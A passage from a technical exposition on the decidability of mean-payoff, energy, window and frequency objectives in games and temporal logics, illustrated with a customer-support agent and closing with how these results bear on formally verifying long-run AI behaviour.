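The difficulty is that the customers can have exponentially many memoryless strategies. Velner and colleagues prove hardness with a game about a logical formula with clauses such as "a or b or not c". The first player names a clause, and the second picks one of its literals (a variable or its negation). Each choice adds 1 to that literal's tally and subtracts 1 from its opposite's. The first player must keep the average of every tally at 0 or above.

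If some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, the second player can always pick literals that are true under that assignment and so never picks both a literal and its opposite. At least one tally then keeps falling. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every memoryless strategy picks some variable x in one clause and "not x" in another. The first player can then alternate between these two clauses so that the changes to the tallies cancel out.

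Upper limit averages are easier because the agent can pursue them one at a time. If it can achieve each one separately from every state, it pursues the first until the running average is close to its target, then the second, and so on, with a smaller margin in each round. The algorithm therefore solves a series of games with a single average and removes the states where the agent loses one of them. It solves at most one game for each pair of an average and a state.

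Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for solving games with even a single average, although the problem is in both NP and coNP. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that recovering a strategy is no easier than solving the game from scratch.

In practice a specification may have only two or three averages. *Hyperplane Separation Technique for Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Velner, 2012) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the number of averages and the size of the weights are fixed. The algorithm searches for multipliers that combine the averages into a single average that the opponent can push below zero.

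For example, suppose that the shop raises its requirement for *handled* from 1/2 to 0.6. If customers only complain, the agent spends exactly 2 for each request it handles, so on average

2·(handled − 0.6) + (1 − spend) = −0.2

At least one of the two brackets must be negative, and the agent can't meet both conditions. The algorithm is still slow, because its time bound includes the number of states raised to the 11th power for two averages and the 18th power for three.

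### Finite memory and reserves

Even without an opponent, the agent may need unlimited memory. Suppose it can serve only one of two groups of customers at a time, and each switch takes a step in which it serves nobody. The specification requires each group to be served on half of all steps in the long run.

If the agent serves each group for n steps before switching, each group's share is n/(2n + 2). This is 0.45 for n = 9 and 0.495 for n = 99, but never 1/2. To reach 1/2 exactly, the agent has to increase n forever. But for specifications of this type, a finite-memory strategy can always come as close to the thresholds as the designer wants, so lowering each threshold slightly is enough to get a controller that can be built.

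With finite memory, these games are equivalent to *energy games*, which add an opponent to the earlier energy problem of keeping totals at 0 or above and let the agent choose its initial reserves. Once the agent fixes a finite-memory strategy, all possible plays are paths in a graph. If the strategy guarantees averages of at least 0, no cycle in this graph can lower a total, because the opponent could repeat that cycle forever and bring an average below 0. Each total can therefore fall only by a limited amount, which a large enough initial reserve covers. Conversely, if a finite-memory strategy never exhausts its reserves, no cycle can lower a total, so the averages are at least 0.

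Finite memory is always enough for the agent in energy games. The proof uses the same argument from Dickson's lemma as the case without an opponent. Once the play returns to a state with every total at least as high as before, the agent can act as it did on the earlier visit.

Energy games are much harder when the initial reserves are given. Bruyère, Hautem and Raskin (2015), in *On the complexity of heterogeneous multidimensional quantitative games*, report that this version is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it can take doubly exponential time, and that the agent may need doubly exponential memory. The opponent can now gain by varying its choices. Velner and colleagues give an example in which reserves of 2 and 0 suffice against any memoryless opponent but not against one with memory.

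### Why "or" makes the winner undecidable

A specification may also allow alternatives, such as "either the long-run average of a is at least 0, or that of b is". Suppose one of the customers' options adds 1 to a and subtracts 2 from b, and the other does the reverse. If they always take the same option, one average is 1 and the specification holds, but if they alternate, both averages are −1/2 and it fails. The interleaving argument therefore fails for "or", and a search through the customers' memoryless strategies can miss a winning strategy that uses memory.

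This alone doesn't make the problem undecidable. An algorithm can still find the winner if the conditions joined by "and" and "or" are all of the form LimInfAvg(v) ≥ c, or all of the form LimSupAvg(v) ≥ c. Velner proved that the problem is undecidable when both forms occur, even with ten numbers on each arrow and every threshold equal to 0.

The proof translates a two-counter machine into a game between a *simulator* and a *checker*. The simulator carries out the machine's commands and loses if it reaches the halt command. The checker can object when it sees a mistake. The simulator has a winning strategy exactly when the machine runs forever.

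Limit averages ignore finite stretches, so a counter that changes by 1 at a single step would have no effect on them. Velner solves this by making one unit of a counter about as large as the whole play was when the simulation began. The game repeats three phases:

1. *Reset.* The players stay here until this phase outweighs everything before it. This gives each tally a known value in proportion to the length of the play.
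2. *Simulation.* If the play has L steps after the reset, the simulator spends about L steps on each command.
3. *Objection.* If the checker objects, it moves the play to a part of the graph that tests one particular claim. The play then returns to the reset.

For one counter, three tallies, *up*, *down* and *guard*, are enough to explain the test for zero. After the reset, *up* and *down* are about L and *guard* is about −L. At each step of the simulation, *guard* falls by 1. If the command leaves the counter unchanged, *up* and *down* each rise by 1. If it increases the counter, *up* rises by 2 and *down* stays the same. If it decreases the counter, *down* rises by 2 and *up* stays the same. When the counter is c, *down* is therefore about c·L smaller than the absolute value of *guard*.

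Suppose that the simulator claims that the counter is zero, and the checker objects that it is positive. Each step of the objection subtracts 1 from *down* and adds 1 to *guard*. Here are the tallies for L = 1,000, after one command that either increased the counter to 1 or left it at 0:

| Moment | Steps so far | guard | down if the counter is 1 | down if the counter is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
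| after the reset | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| after one command | 2,000 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| after 1,500 steps of objection | 3,500 | −500 | −500 | 500 |
| after 2,000 steps of objection | 4,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

If the counter is 1, the checker can stop after 1,500 steps, when *down* and *guard* both average −1/7. If the counter is 0, the two tallies reach zero together, so they are never both negative. With L = 1,000,000, all the numbers are a thousand times larger, but the averages are the same. A mistake therefore has the same effect late in the play as early on.

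The simulator's winning condition includes the clause

(LimInfAvg(up) ≥ 0 ∧ LimInfAvg(down) ≥ 0) ∨ LimSupAvg(guard) ≥ 0

To violate the clause, the checker must push the average of *up* or *down* clearly below zero again and again, while the average of *guard* stays clearly below zero from some point on. The checker can do this if the simulator makes a mistake in every simulation. The clause needs both types of limit average because a lower limit is negative even if the average only dips clearly below zero again and again, while an upper limit is negative only if the average stays clearly below zero from some point on.

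The simulator could try to hide a mistake by spending too little time on a command. Two further tallies prevent this. Each step of a command moves one unit from one tally to the other, and the simulator should move on when the first is empty. If it moves on too early or too late, the checker can object in the same way, using a second guard. Two more tallies make the simulator lose if it stays in a reset forever. With *up* and *down* for each of the two counters, this makes ten tallies.

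If the machine halts after N commands, an honest simulation is at most about N + 1 times as long as the play before it. One unit of a counter is then at least about 1/(N + 1) of the play, so the checker can punish every mistake by a fixed amount. A simulator that makes no mistakes reaches the halt command and loses. If the machine never halts, the simulator plays honestly and makes each reset more precise than the last, so the checker's gain from objecting tends to zero.

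In the previous section's proof about weighted automata, an automaton could choose a different check on each run. The checker in this game has only one play and must object during it. Without resets, a mistake about one counter could cancel the effect of an earlier mistake about the other.

LTLlim contains all of Velner's conditions, so synthesis for it is undecidable, although model checking needs only polynomial memory. The same proof shows that no algorithm can compute the best value a player can guarantee in games with mean-payoff expressions. Inclusion between those expressions is still decidable.

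### Finite memory and Hilbert's tenth problem

Real controllers have finite memory, but restricting the problem to such controllers is not known to make it decidable. *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Velner, 2012) shows that an algorithm can compute the best value that finite-memory strategies can reach or approach. But deciding whether some finite-memory strategy reaches a given threshold is exactly as hard as *Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, the problem of determining whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions.

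Polynomial equations arise because both players' proportions matter. In a simplified version of Velner's construction, the users repeatedly choose left or right. After "left", the agent divides its time between two loops in the proportions q₁ and q₂. After "right", it divides its time between two other loops in the proportions p₁ and p₂. The loops change two tallies, A and B:

| Loop | Share | A | B |
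|---|---|---|---|
| first loop after "left" | q₁ | +1 | 0 |
| second loop after "left" | q₂ | 0 | −1 |
| first loop after "right" | p₁ | −1 | 0 |
| second loop after "right" | p₂ | 0 | +1 |

If the users arrange for a share λ of the time to follow "left", the long-run averages are

A = λq₁ − (1 − λ)p₁ and B = (1 − λ)p₂ − λq₂

The specification requires that A and B are never both positive and never both negative. If p₁/q₁ and p₂/q₂ differ, the users can violate it by choosing λ so that λ/(1 − λ) lies between them. For example, if q₁ = q₂ = 1/2, p₁ = 1/3 and p₂ = 2/3, then λ = 1/2 makes both averages 1/12. The agent is safe only if p₁·q₂ = p₂·q₁, an equation between products of unknowns. With more loops and some linear conditions, such equations can express any polynomial equation.

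Without an opponent, a finite-memory strategy eventually repeats a cycle, so each loop's share of that cycle must be rational. An equation such as x² = 2 has a real solution but no rational one. In the corresponding game, finite-memory strategies come arbitrarily close to the threshold, but none reaches it.

The best value changes continuously with the shares, so it is the same whether the shares are fractions or arbitrary real numbers. This makes it computable, because Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides all statements about addition and multiplication of real numbers. A designer who accepts a small margin can therefore try finite-memory strategies one by one until one comes within that margin of the best value, and this search always ends.

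Restricting memory can make the exact question harder. If a specification combines only conditions of the form LimInfAvg(v) ≤ c, using "and" and "or", an algorithm can find the winner when both players have unlimited memory. With finite memory, finding the winner is at least as hard as Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals.

When Velner proved this, nobody knew whether that problem was decidable. *ℚ∖ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 7 unknowns* (July 2026) still describes it as open. In October, *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released a preprint with a proof that the problem is undecidable. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) treats the result as established and extends the work to other number systems. If the proof is correct, Velner's equivalence means that no algorithm can decide the exact threshold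 question for finite-memory strategies either. The method for computing the best value is unaffected.

### Totals, hidden states and recursion

Three other changes to these games make them undecidable even when the specification contains no "or".

A *total-payoff game* replaces averages with totals, so the limit of the running sums must reach a threshold. With one total, memoryless strategies are enough for both players. In *Extending finite-memory determinacy by Boolean combination of winning conditions*, Le Roux, Pauly and Randour (2018) report a result of Chatterjee, Doyen, Randour and Raskin that games with several totals are undecidable. A fixed surplus or deficit changes the limit of the running sums but not the limit average.

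Hidden information makes these games undecidable even with only one average. Degorre and colleagues showed this in 2010 with a theorem that also implies that inclusion is undecidable for limit-average automata. The support agent would face such a game if it couldn't tell whether a complaint is genuine.

The third change is to allow recursion. In a *recursive game*, a module can call other modules or itself, as when an agent starts a subtask that starts further subtasks. A *modular* strategy chooses moves within a module using only the history of the current call. Chatterjee and Velner prove that games with several averages are undecidable under modular strategies, while games with one average are NP-complete. If strategies may use the whole history, the problem is undecidable even with one average. If the agent also makes all the choices, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any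 number of averages.

### Synthesis from LTL with averages

A useful specification usually combines averages with ordinary temporal requirements. The standard method translates an LTL formula into a *parity condition*, which gives each state a whole-number priority. A play meets the condition if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

*Mean-payoff parity games* combine a parity condition with one limit average, and an algorithm can find the winner. The agent may need unlimited memory, for example to review infinitely often while handling requests on 100 per cent of steps in the long run. The reviews must then become ever rarer, because repeating any fixed cycle that includes a review gives an average below 1. If the shop accepts 99 per cent, the agent can repeat a cycle of 99 handled requests and one review.

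*Energy parity games* combine a parity condition with running totals that must never become negative. Le Roux and colleagues note in their survey of earlier results that finite memory is enough for these games, even with several totals. This makes the games a good basis for practical tools.

Aaron Bohy, Véronique Bruyère, Emmanuel Filiot and Jean-François Raskin used both kinds of game in *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2013). They proved that synthesis for an LTL formula together with a threshold on one limit average is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for LTL alone. For practical use, they built a tool that uses energy games to search for finite-memory controllers.

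For games with several averages and a parity condition, Najib also uses energy parity games to give an algorithm for finite-memory strategies, and describes the case of unlimited memory as open. The interleaving argument seems to settle that case for lower limit averages joined by "and". If two plays meet a parity condition, so does any interleaving of them, because the larger of two even numbers is even. By Kopczyński's theorem, the opponent then needs only memoryless strategies, and an algorithm can go through all of them. For each one, it searches the remaining graph for a component in which the agent can achieve the averages and the highest priority is even. The agent can then meet both conditions by making increasingly rare detours, as in model checking for LTLlim.

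A shop can therefore choose any LTL formula and any list of lower bounds on lower limit averages, and ask for a controller that satisfies them all. If its specification also contains "or", it can try to synthesise a controller for each alternative separately. Any controller it finds is correct, but if every attempt fails, there may still be a strategy that chooses between the alternatives depending on what the customers do.

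## Restrictions on span, structure and probability that restore decidability

Adding running totals to LTL makes it undecidable, while limit averages are unaffected by any finite period of bad behaviour. Several restrictions restore decidability and keep some control over finite behaviour. They limit how long a deficit may last, which stretches of a run count, how many measurements are in progress at once, how freely the system can switch between loops, or how often a formula can test a total. Probability instead lets a checker ignore some runs.

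### Averages that must recover within a window

In *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013), Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues require an average to recover within a bounded number of steps. As before, subtracting the threshold from every value turns this into a requirement that sums reach 0. A *window* opens at every step and closes as soon as the sum of the values since then is at least 0. With a *fixed* window of length ℓ, there must be a point after which every window closes within ℓ steps. In the *direct* version, every window must do so from the first step.

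Here is the support agent's eight-step run from the first section, followed by another review:

| Step | State | credit | Window closes at step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | review | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | answer | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | refund | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | answer | −1 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | voucher | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | review | +3 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | answer | −1 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | answer | −1 | 9 | 2 |
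| 9 | review | +3 | 9 | 1 |

With a window of 4, the run fails at step 2. Four unreviewed actions bring the sum to −4, and the review at step 6 raises it only to −1. A review makes up for at most three unreviewed actions. For this agent, a direct window of 4 therefore means that any four consecutive steps include a review, which plain LTL can express.

For each quantity, a checker needs to track only the age and the sum of the oldest open window. When the window from step 3 closes at step 6, the windows from steps 4 and 5 must have closed too, because the sum from step 3 was still negative when they opened, so the rest of the stretch has to contribute more than 0. The age is at most ℓ and the sum can't fall below −ℓ·W, where W is the largest absolute value in the structure, so finitely many states are enough.

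The specification can therefore no longer encode a two-counter machine. A counter must be able to hold its value for any number of steps, but here a deficit must disappear within ℓ steps, and the checker discards any surplus as soon as a window closes.

In a game with one quantity, Chatterjee and colleagues find the winner in time polynomial in the size of the graph, the length of the window and the number of digits in the weights. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary limit averages. With a fixed window and two or more quantities, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, and therefore decidable, unlike the corresponding games with several totals.

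Their algorithm contains an error, at least as printed. For each i up to ℓ, it computes the best sum that the agent can guarantee after exactly i steps, and it accepts a state if one of these sums is at least 0. This test is too strict when the customers choose the route. Suppose ℓ = 2 and the customers can choose between a loop with the values 0, −1, +1 and a loop with the values −1, +1. Every window closes within two steps, whatever they choose. But the sum is −1 after one step of the second loop and after two steps of the first, so the algorithm rejects the state. It should instead compute the best value that the agent can guarantee for the highest sum reached during the first i steps, which takes no longer.

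A *bounded* window objective requires each run to have some length, not fixed in advance, within which all its windows close from some point on. This differs from a limit average. Suppose that after an answer, customers can keep the agent waiting, with 0 credit per step, before a review adds 3. If they make it wait 1 step the first time, 2 steps the second time, and so on, the limit average of the credit is still at least 0. Every window closes, but because the waits keep growing, no single length is enough for all the windows from any point on, and the run fails the bounded window objective.

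The customers would lose if they made the agent wait forever, because only the windows already open would stay open, and every later window would close immediately with a sum of 0. To win, the customers have to end each wait and make the next one longer, which takes unlimited memory.

If the agent can guarantee some bound in a game with n states and values of up to W, it can guarantee a bound of (n − 1)(n·W + 1) steps. With 4 states and values of up to 3, this is 39 steps. For one quantity, deciding whether the agent can guarantee some bound is in both NP and coNP, but is at least as hard as solving games with limit averages. For several quantities, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no primitive recursive algorithm exists, and they give no other algorithm. A specification writer should therefore fix a bound, even a large one, rather than ask whether one exists.

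Under a window condition, the agent cannot save credit for later. If it alternates between reviews and answers fifty times, it has a credit of 100, but four answers in a row still violate a direct window of 4. A requirement that lets the agent use credit earned at any time in the past has to be stated with a reserve instead of a window.

### Sums over selected stretches

A window specifies a stretch by its length. The logic of Baier and colleagues, used earlier in the proof about xzero marks, selects stretches with a deterministic finite automaton instead. It adds assertions about these stretches to LTL with past operators, and it covers properties from several other formalisms. The logic is undecidable in general, so the question is which automata make it decidable.

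Model checking is decidable if the automata have no cycles, except that a state of permanent rejection may have a loop, since no stretch that reaches it counts. An acyclic automaton with m states can visit each state only once, so it accepts stretches of fewer than m steps. At any moment, fewer than m of these are in progress, and each has a sum between −m·W and m·W. A checker can guess at every step whether the assertion is true, follow the stretches that begin there, and check the guess within m steps. This needs only polynomial memory, so model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain LTL.

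For example, an automaton with five states in a row can express the window of 4. It selects all stretches of one to four steps, and the requirement is that at every step at least one of them has a credit of 0 or more. Unlike a window, an automaton can also select stretches by the events in them, such as only those that begin with a refund and contain no voucher.

The assertion that made the logic undecidable was "every stretch from the start to a state marked xzero has total weight 0". Its automaton needs a loop, because the mark may come after any number of steps, and the total can grow without limit in the meantime. Decidability depends on whether the automaton can loop in this way, so limiting its size would not have helped, since it is already tiny.

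A loop also doesn't break decidability wherever a saturating counter gives the exact answer, as it does for "at most 20 spent between two reviews". But an acyclic automaton can't express "between any two reviews, refunds promised and refunds paid balance exactly", because the reviews may be arbitrarily far apart and the balance can rise and fall.

### A limited number of open measurements

Average response time requires stretches of any length. For a request r, a grant g and an idle step #, take the sequence

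r r r # r g r g

The grant at step 6 answers four requests, which have waited 5, 4, 3 and 1 steps. The fifth and last request waits 1 step, so the average response time is (5 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2.8.

An ordinary weighted automaton cannot compute this average for all infinite words, because its limit averages always lie between its lowest and highest weight, while response times can be arbitrarily long. *Nested Weighted Limit-Average Automata of Bounded Width* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop, 2016) therefore uses the nested automata mentioned earlier. At each request, the main automaton starts another automaton, which counts the steps until the next grant and returns the count. The main automaton takes the limit average of these counts, ignoring steps without a request.

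The *width* is the largest number of measurements that can be open at once. In the example it has to be at least 4. If a shop's queue holds at most five complaints, a width of 5 is enough to measure how long they wait. If each complaint is resolved before the next one arrives, a width of 1 is enough.

Two features keep such automata from simulating a two-counter machine. First, the automata can increase and decrease open measurements, but no transition depends on a measurement's value, so a run cannot test a counter for zero and act on the result. Second, the width is bounded, so finitely many states can record which measurements are open and what must happen before each one closes.

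To find the lowest possible average, the algorithm first checks whether the averages can be arbitrarily low, which can happen if measurements may be negative. If they can't, it is enough to consider words that eventually repeat a block forever, because their averages come arbitrarily close to the lowest value. The average for such a word is the sum of the changes to all open measurements during one repetition, divided by the number of measurements that begin in it. In the example, the numbers of open requests between consecutive steps are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 0 and 1. They add up to 14, and dividing by the five requests gives 2.8 again.

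For a fixed width, deciding whether some word has a value below the threshold takes polynomial time, as it does for ordinary limit-average automata. If the width is part of the input, written in unary, the problem is PSPACE-complete. For deterministic automata, both results also hold for deciding whether all words have a value below the threshold. An algorithm can also check whether a given automaton stays within a given width.

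Without a bound on the width, questions about waiting times are still decidable for deterministic automata, because waiting times can't be negative. The known algorithm for deterministic automata with non-negative measurements needs exponential memory. When measurements can include both positive and negative changes, Chatterjee and colleagues describe decidability as open. An example of this open case is "on average, the agent's credit does not fall between a complaint and its resolution", for a shop that accepts any number of complaints at once.

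### Structures without competing loops

One can also restrict the system instead of the formulas. A Kripke structure is *flat* if every state lies on at most one simple loop. A run of a flat structure goes round one loop some number of times, leaves it permanently, goes round another, and eventually stays in a loop forever. A finite list of numbers therefore describes the whole run.

The addition program from the section on two-counter machines has a flat graph. Its only loops are the one that moves a unit from x to y and the one at the halt command. An algorithm can compute how many times the first loop must repeat before x reaches zero. The undecidability proof needs programs that can return to an earlier loop after going through a different one, for instance to double a number repeatedly, which a flat graph does not allow.

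The support agent's graph is not flat, since *answer* lies on a loop with itself, another with *refund* and several more. But we can unroll part of its behaviour into a flat graph: one review, n answers, m vouchers, a second review and then answers forever. Does some run of this shape keep Avg(ok) at 0.95 or above at every step? This is an EG question, which is undecidable for structures in general. Here the average is lowest at the last voucher, where it is (1 + n)/(1 + n + m), so the condition holds throughout exactly when

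19m ≤ n + 1

One voucher requires at least 18 earlier answers, two require at least 37, and so on. The condition "at every step" reduces to a single inequality because checking the first and last rounds of each loop is enough.

Decker and colleagues compare several logics on general and flat structures. Frequency-until is the operator U^c from the section on majority and frequency. Counting variables mark a position in a run so that formulas can compare how often different facts have held since that position.

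| Logic | Any structure | Flat structure |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| LTL with frequency-until | undecidable | NEXPTIME |
| CTL with frequency-until | exponential time | exponential time |
| CTL* with frequency-until | undecidable | EXPSPACE |
| LTL or CTL with counting variables | undecidable | decidable |

A problem is in NEXPTIME if an algorithm that can guess solves it in at most exponential time. For counting variables, they translate the question into an extension of Presburger arithmetic that can express that two conditions have the same number of solutions. This theory is decidable, but they describe its complexity as open.

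CTL with frequency-until is decidable without any restriction on the structure. Each operator starts its own count and has its own path quantifier, so the algorithm can handle the operators one at a time. For ok U^0.95 review, a single counter tracks the policy balance from the section on invariants, starting at the current step, and this balance must be at least 0 just before a review. As with single sums, the problem remains decidable with one counter. In LTL, however, several frequency conditions can apply to the same run, and together they can simulate two counters.

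Flatness excludes most real systems, including any agent that decides at each request whether to pay a refund or call for a review. Decker and colleagues suggest using flat graphs as partial models of such systems. Any violation a checker finds in a partial model also occurs in the full system, and the checker can try larger and larger flat graphs. But it may never find a violation that requires endless switching between loops, so the method is better at finding faults than at proving their absence.

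### Tests at a fixed number of moments

The percentage operators of Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn also become manageable if a formula can test each percentage at only one moment. Their decidable logic allows any plain LTL formula, together with formulas of the form

F(ψ ∧ P ψ′)

where ψ and ψ′ are plain LTL formulas and P sets a percentage for the earlier steps at which ψ′ held. "And" and "or" may join these formulas, but negation may not apply to them, and a percentage operator may not contain another one. Runs are finite.

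For example, F(review ∧ P_{<95%} ok) means that at some review, fewer than 95 per cent of the earlier actions were within policy. To check this, an automaton guesses which review it is. It labels all earlier steps with b and those among them that were within policy with s. At the end of the run, the number of s-labels and the number of b-labels must satisfy

100·(number of s) < 95·(number of b)

With 28 good actions in 30 steps, this is 2,800 < 2,850, so the condition holds.

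An automaton with such a final test is a *Parikh automaton*. It reads a finite word like an ordinary finite automaton, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state and the numbers of the different letters satisfy a given system of linear inequalities. Deciding whether a Parikh automaton accepts any word is in NP. The labels matter because they turn a test in the middle of a run into a test at the end: the automaton stops adding labels at the chosen review, so the counts stay as they were. (The printed proof exchanges the two counts in the inequality. It also allows the automaton to leave out s-labels, which would make an upper limit too easy to meet. Requiring an s-label at every matching step corrects this.)

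A formula with n percentage conditions tests percentages at only n moments, however long the run is. A two-counter machine can test its counters any number of times, so the formula cannot check a whole computation. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn show that satisfiability and model checking for this logic are in NEXPTIME, and they conjecture that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete.

Their model checking looks for one run that satisfies a formula. Since the logic has no negation, a requirement on all runs can be checked this way only if the logic can express its violation. To check that the record is at least 95 per cent at every review, a writer can ask for a run with a review at which it is lower. If there is no such run, the requirement holds. But the logic cannot be used to check that every run reaches some review with a record of at least 95 per cent. A violation would be a run on which the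 record is below 95 per cent at every review, and expressing that takes G in front of a percentage, which the logic does not allow.

On an infinite run there is no final step, so a Parikh automaton needs another rule for when to test its counts. The earlier results on running sums determine what happens, since a quantitative structure can keep the same counts:

| When the counts must pass the test | Corresponding operator | Does some infinite run pass? |
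|---|---|---|
| at one moment | EF | decidable |
| again and again | EGF | decidable |
| at every step | EG | undecidable |
| at every step from some point on | EFG | undecidable |

The first row is close to the finite case, because after the test the run only has to continue.

### Runs of probability zero

So far the graph of the support agent has had no probabilities, and a requirement had to hold on every run. A *Markov chain* gives each arrow a probability. Suppose that the shop has measured these:

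| From | to answer | to refund | to voucher | to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| review | 1 | – | – | – |
| answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| refund | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| voucher | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the long run, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. Solving the resulting linear equations gives the share of steps spent on each action: 62.5 per cent answers, 18.75 per cent reviews, 12.5 per cent refunds and 6.25 per cent vouchers. With probability one, the running averages converge to these shares. In the long run, the agent is therefore within policy on 93.75 per cent of steps, spends 0.3125 a step and loses 0.25 credits a step.

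Therefore LimInfAvg(ok) ≥ 0.9 holds with probability one. It does not hold on every run, because the agent might issue vouchers forever. After each voucher, the probability of another is 1/2, so the probability that they never stop is zero. For the same reason, GF review holds with probability one but not on every run.

In *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*, Vojtěch Forejt and Jan Krčál show that for Markov chains, computing the probability that a formula with the operator G^p ("with frequency at least p") holds is no harder than for plain LTL. With probability one, a run enters a strongly connected component that it cannot leave, where each frequency has one fixed value. Once there, G^p has a single truth value for the rest of the run, like a limit average in LTLlim. This is also true if the operator contains a temporal formula. For instance, vouchers with a review directly after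 them make up 0.0625 × 0.5, or 3.125 per cent, of all steps.

In a *Markov decision process*, the agent chooses some of the steps and chance determines the others. The problem is to find the highest probability with which any strategy can satisfy the formula. Forejt and Krčál solve this only for p = 1 and for formulas in which no negation occurs outside a G^p operator. With p = 1, exceptions may continue forever, but their share must tend to zero. The result does not cover lower values of p, such as 95 per cent.

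Adding probability does not by itself make requirements on running totals decidable. If a finite run is enough to show that a requirement is violated, that run has positive probability, so the requirement holds with probability one exactly when it holds on every run. For example, the support agent violates "Avg(ok) is always at least 0.9" with positive probability, because it may begin with review, answer, voucher, which brings the average down to 2/3.

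The translation of two-counter machines still works, for the same reason. Suppose both branches after each test have probability 1/2. Some run satisfies the formula Proper U halt, from the section on running sums, exactly when the machine halts, and such a run reaches the halt command after finitely many steps. The formula therefore has probability greater than zero exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether its probability is greater than zero. Probability helps with long-run frequencies, where exceptional runs can have probability zero, but exact tests on running totals remain difficult.

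### What each restriction bounds

| Restriction | What it bounds | Cost of checking | A requirement or system it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed windows | how long a deficit may last | polynomial time for one quantity and a window of polynomial length | using credit saved long ago |
| sums selected by acyclic automata | the length of each stretch | polynomial memory | an exact balance between any two reviews |
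| nested automata of fixed width | how many measurements are open at once | polynomial time | the average change in credit per complaint, with an unlimited queue |
| flat structures | how often a run can switch between loops | NEXPTIME for LTL with frequency-until | an agent that chooses freely at each request |
| percentages without negation, on finite runs | how many moments a formula tests | NEXPTIME | "every run reaches a review with a good record" |
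| long-run frequencies in Markov chains | which runs count: those of total probability zero do not | as for plain LTL | exact tests of running totals |

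## What specification writers can require of long-run AI behaviour

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers prove AI systems safe instead of relying on tests alone, since testers can overlook serious failures. In this proposal, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a *verifier* provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If the specification concerns costs, error rates or waiting times over an unlimited period, the decidability results in the earlier sections determine whether a general verifier for it can exist.

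The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the selection for Technical Area 2, which ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists as cancelled. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says the programme is building an open-source toolkit for fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified artefacts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme will apply the toolkit to cybersecurity and that Dalrymple is becoming a technical adviser.

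### What a proof presupposes

The decision procedures need a finite graph. A language model is far too large to write down as one, but a specification writer can treat it as a source of arbitrary choices and draw an arrow for every action that the surrounding software permits. The support agent's graph is a small example.

Such a graph contains runs that the real agent would never produce. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this conservative overapproximation where it is feasible. It is safe for requirements on all runs, because if every run of the larger model meets the requirement, so does every real run. But an agent can wrongly pass AG EF review, "a review always stays possible", because the model may contain a path to a review that the real agent cannot take. In synthesis, the model may add moves only for the environment, because the controller might depend on a move that the agent doesn't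 have.

The numbers also have to measure the harm. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for language-model agents that sets aside the maximum number of tokens before each call. It states that its counters do not represent provider billing or money spent, so a proof about the counters does not by itself prove anything about spending. The variable *ok* has a similar problem, since someone has to judge whether each action is within policy. If the judge misses one violation in ten, a proven error rate of 5 per cent could mean a real rate of about 5.6 per cent.

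### Eight requirements for the support agent

Some of the requirements below need extra variables. *Handled* is true for answers and refunds. *Wait* is 1 at each step when a forbidden voucher awaits review, and *start* is 1 when such a wait begins. Close₄(credit) means the credit, added up from the current step, is at least 0 after one, two, three or four steps. *Rules* is a condition on the agent's choice of operating mode, explained below.

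| Requirement | Formula | Checking | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap: total spending never exceeds 100 | G(Sum(spend) ≤ 100) | decidable | decidable |
| Running record: the share of actions within policy never falls below 95% | G(Avg(ok) ≥ 0.95) | decidable | decidable |
| Review reserve: with a large enough starting credit c, the credit never runs out | G(c + Sum(credit) ≥ 0) for some c | decidable | decidable |
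| Error rate: in the long run, at most 5% of actions are outside policy | LimSupAvg(¬ok) ≤ 0.05 | decidable | decidable |
| Response time: the average wait for a review never exceeds 2 steps | G(Sum(wait) ≤ 2·Sum(start)) | decidable | decidable |
| Recovery: every shortfall in credit closes within 4 steps | G Close₄(credit) | decidable | decidable |
| Conditional promise: if the agent always chooses its mode by the rules, a review comes | G Rules → F review | undecidable | undecidable |
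| Trade: either the agent is accurate and productive in the long run, or its share of reviews keeps returning to about 25% | (LimInfAvg(ok) ≥ 0.99 ∧ LimInfAvg(handled) ≥ 0.5) ∨ LimSupAvg(review) ≥ 0.25 | decidable | no general algorithm |

The agent from the first section violates all of these except the conditional promise, which needs modes that the agent doesn't have. A single run with a review, an answer, and then vouchers forever is enough to show the violations.

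A saturating counter turns the spending cap into plain LTL, and a window of four steps also needs only finitely many states. The running record and the response time are invariants in EFΣ. In a game, each becomes a reserve that starts at zero and must never go negative. The reserve for the running record is the policy balance, which changes by +1 or −19 per action. In the reserve for the response time, each new wait adds 2 and each waiting step subtracts 1.

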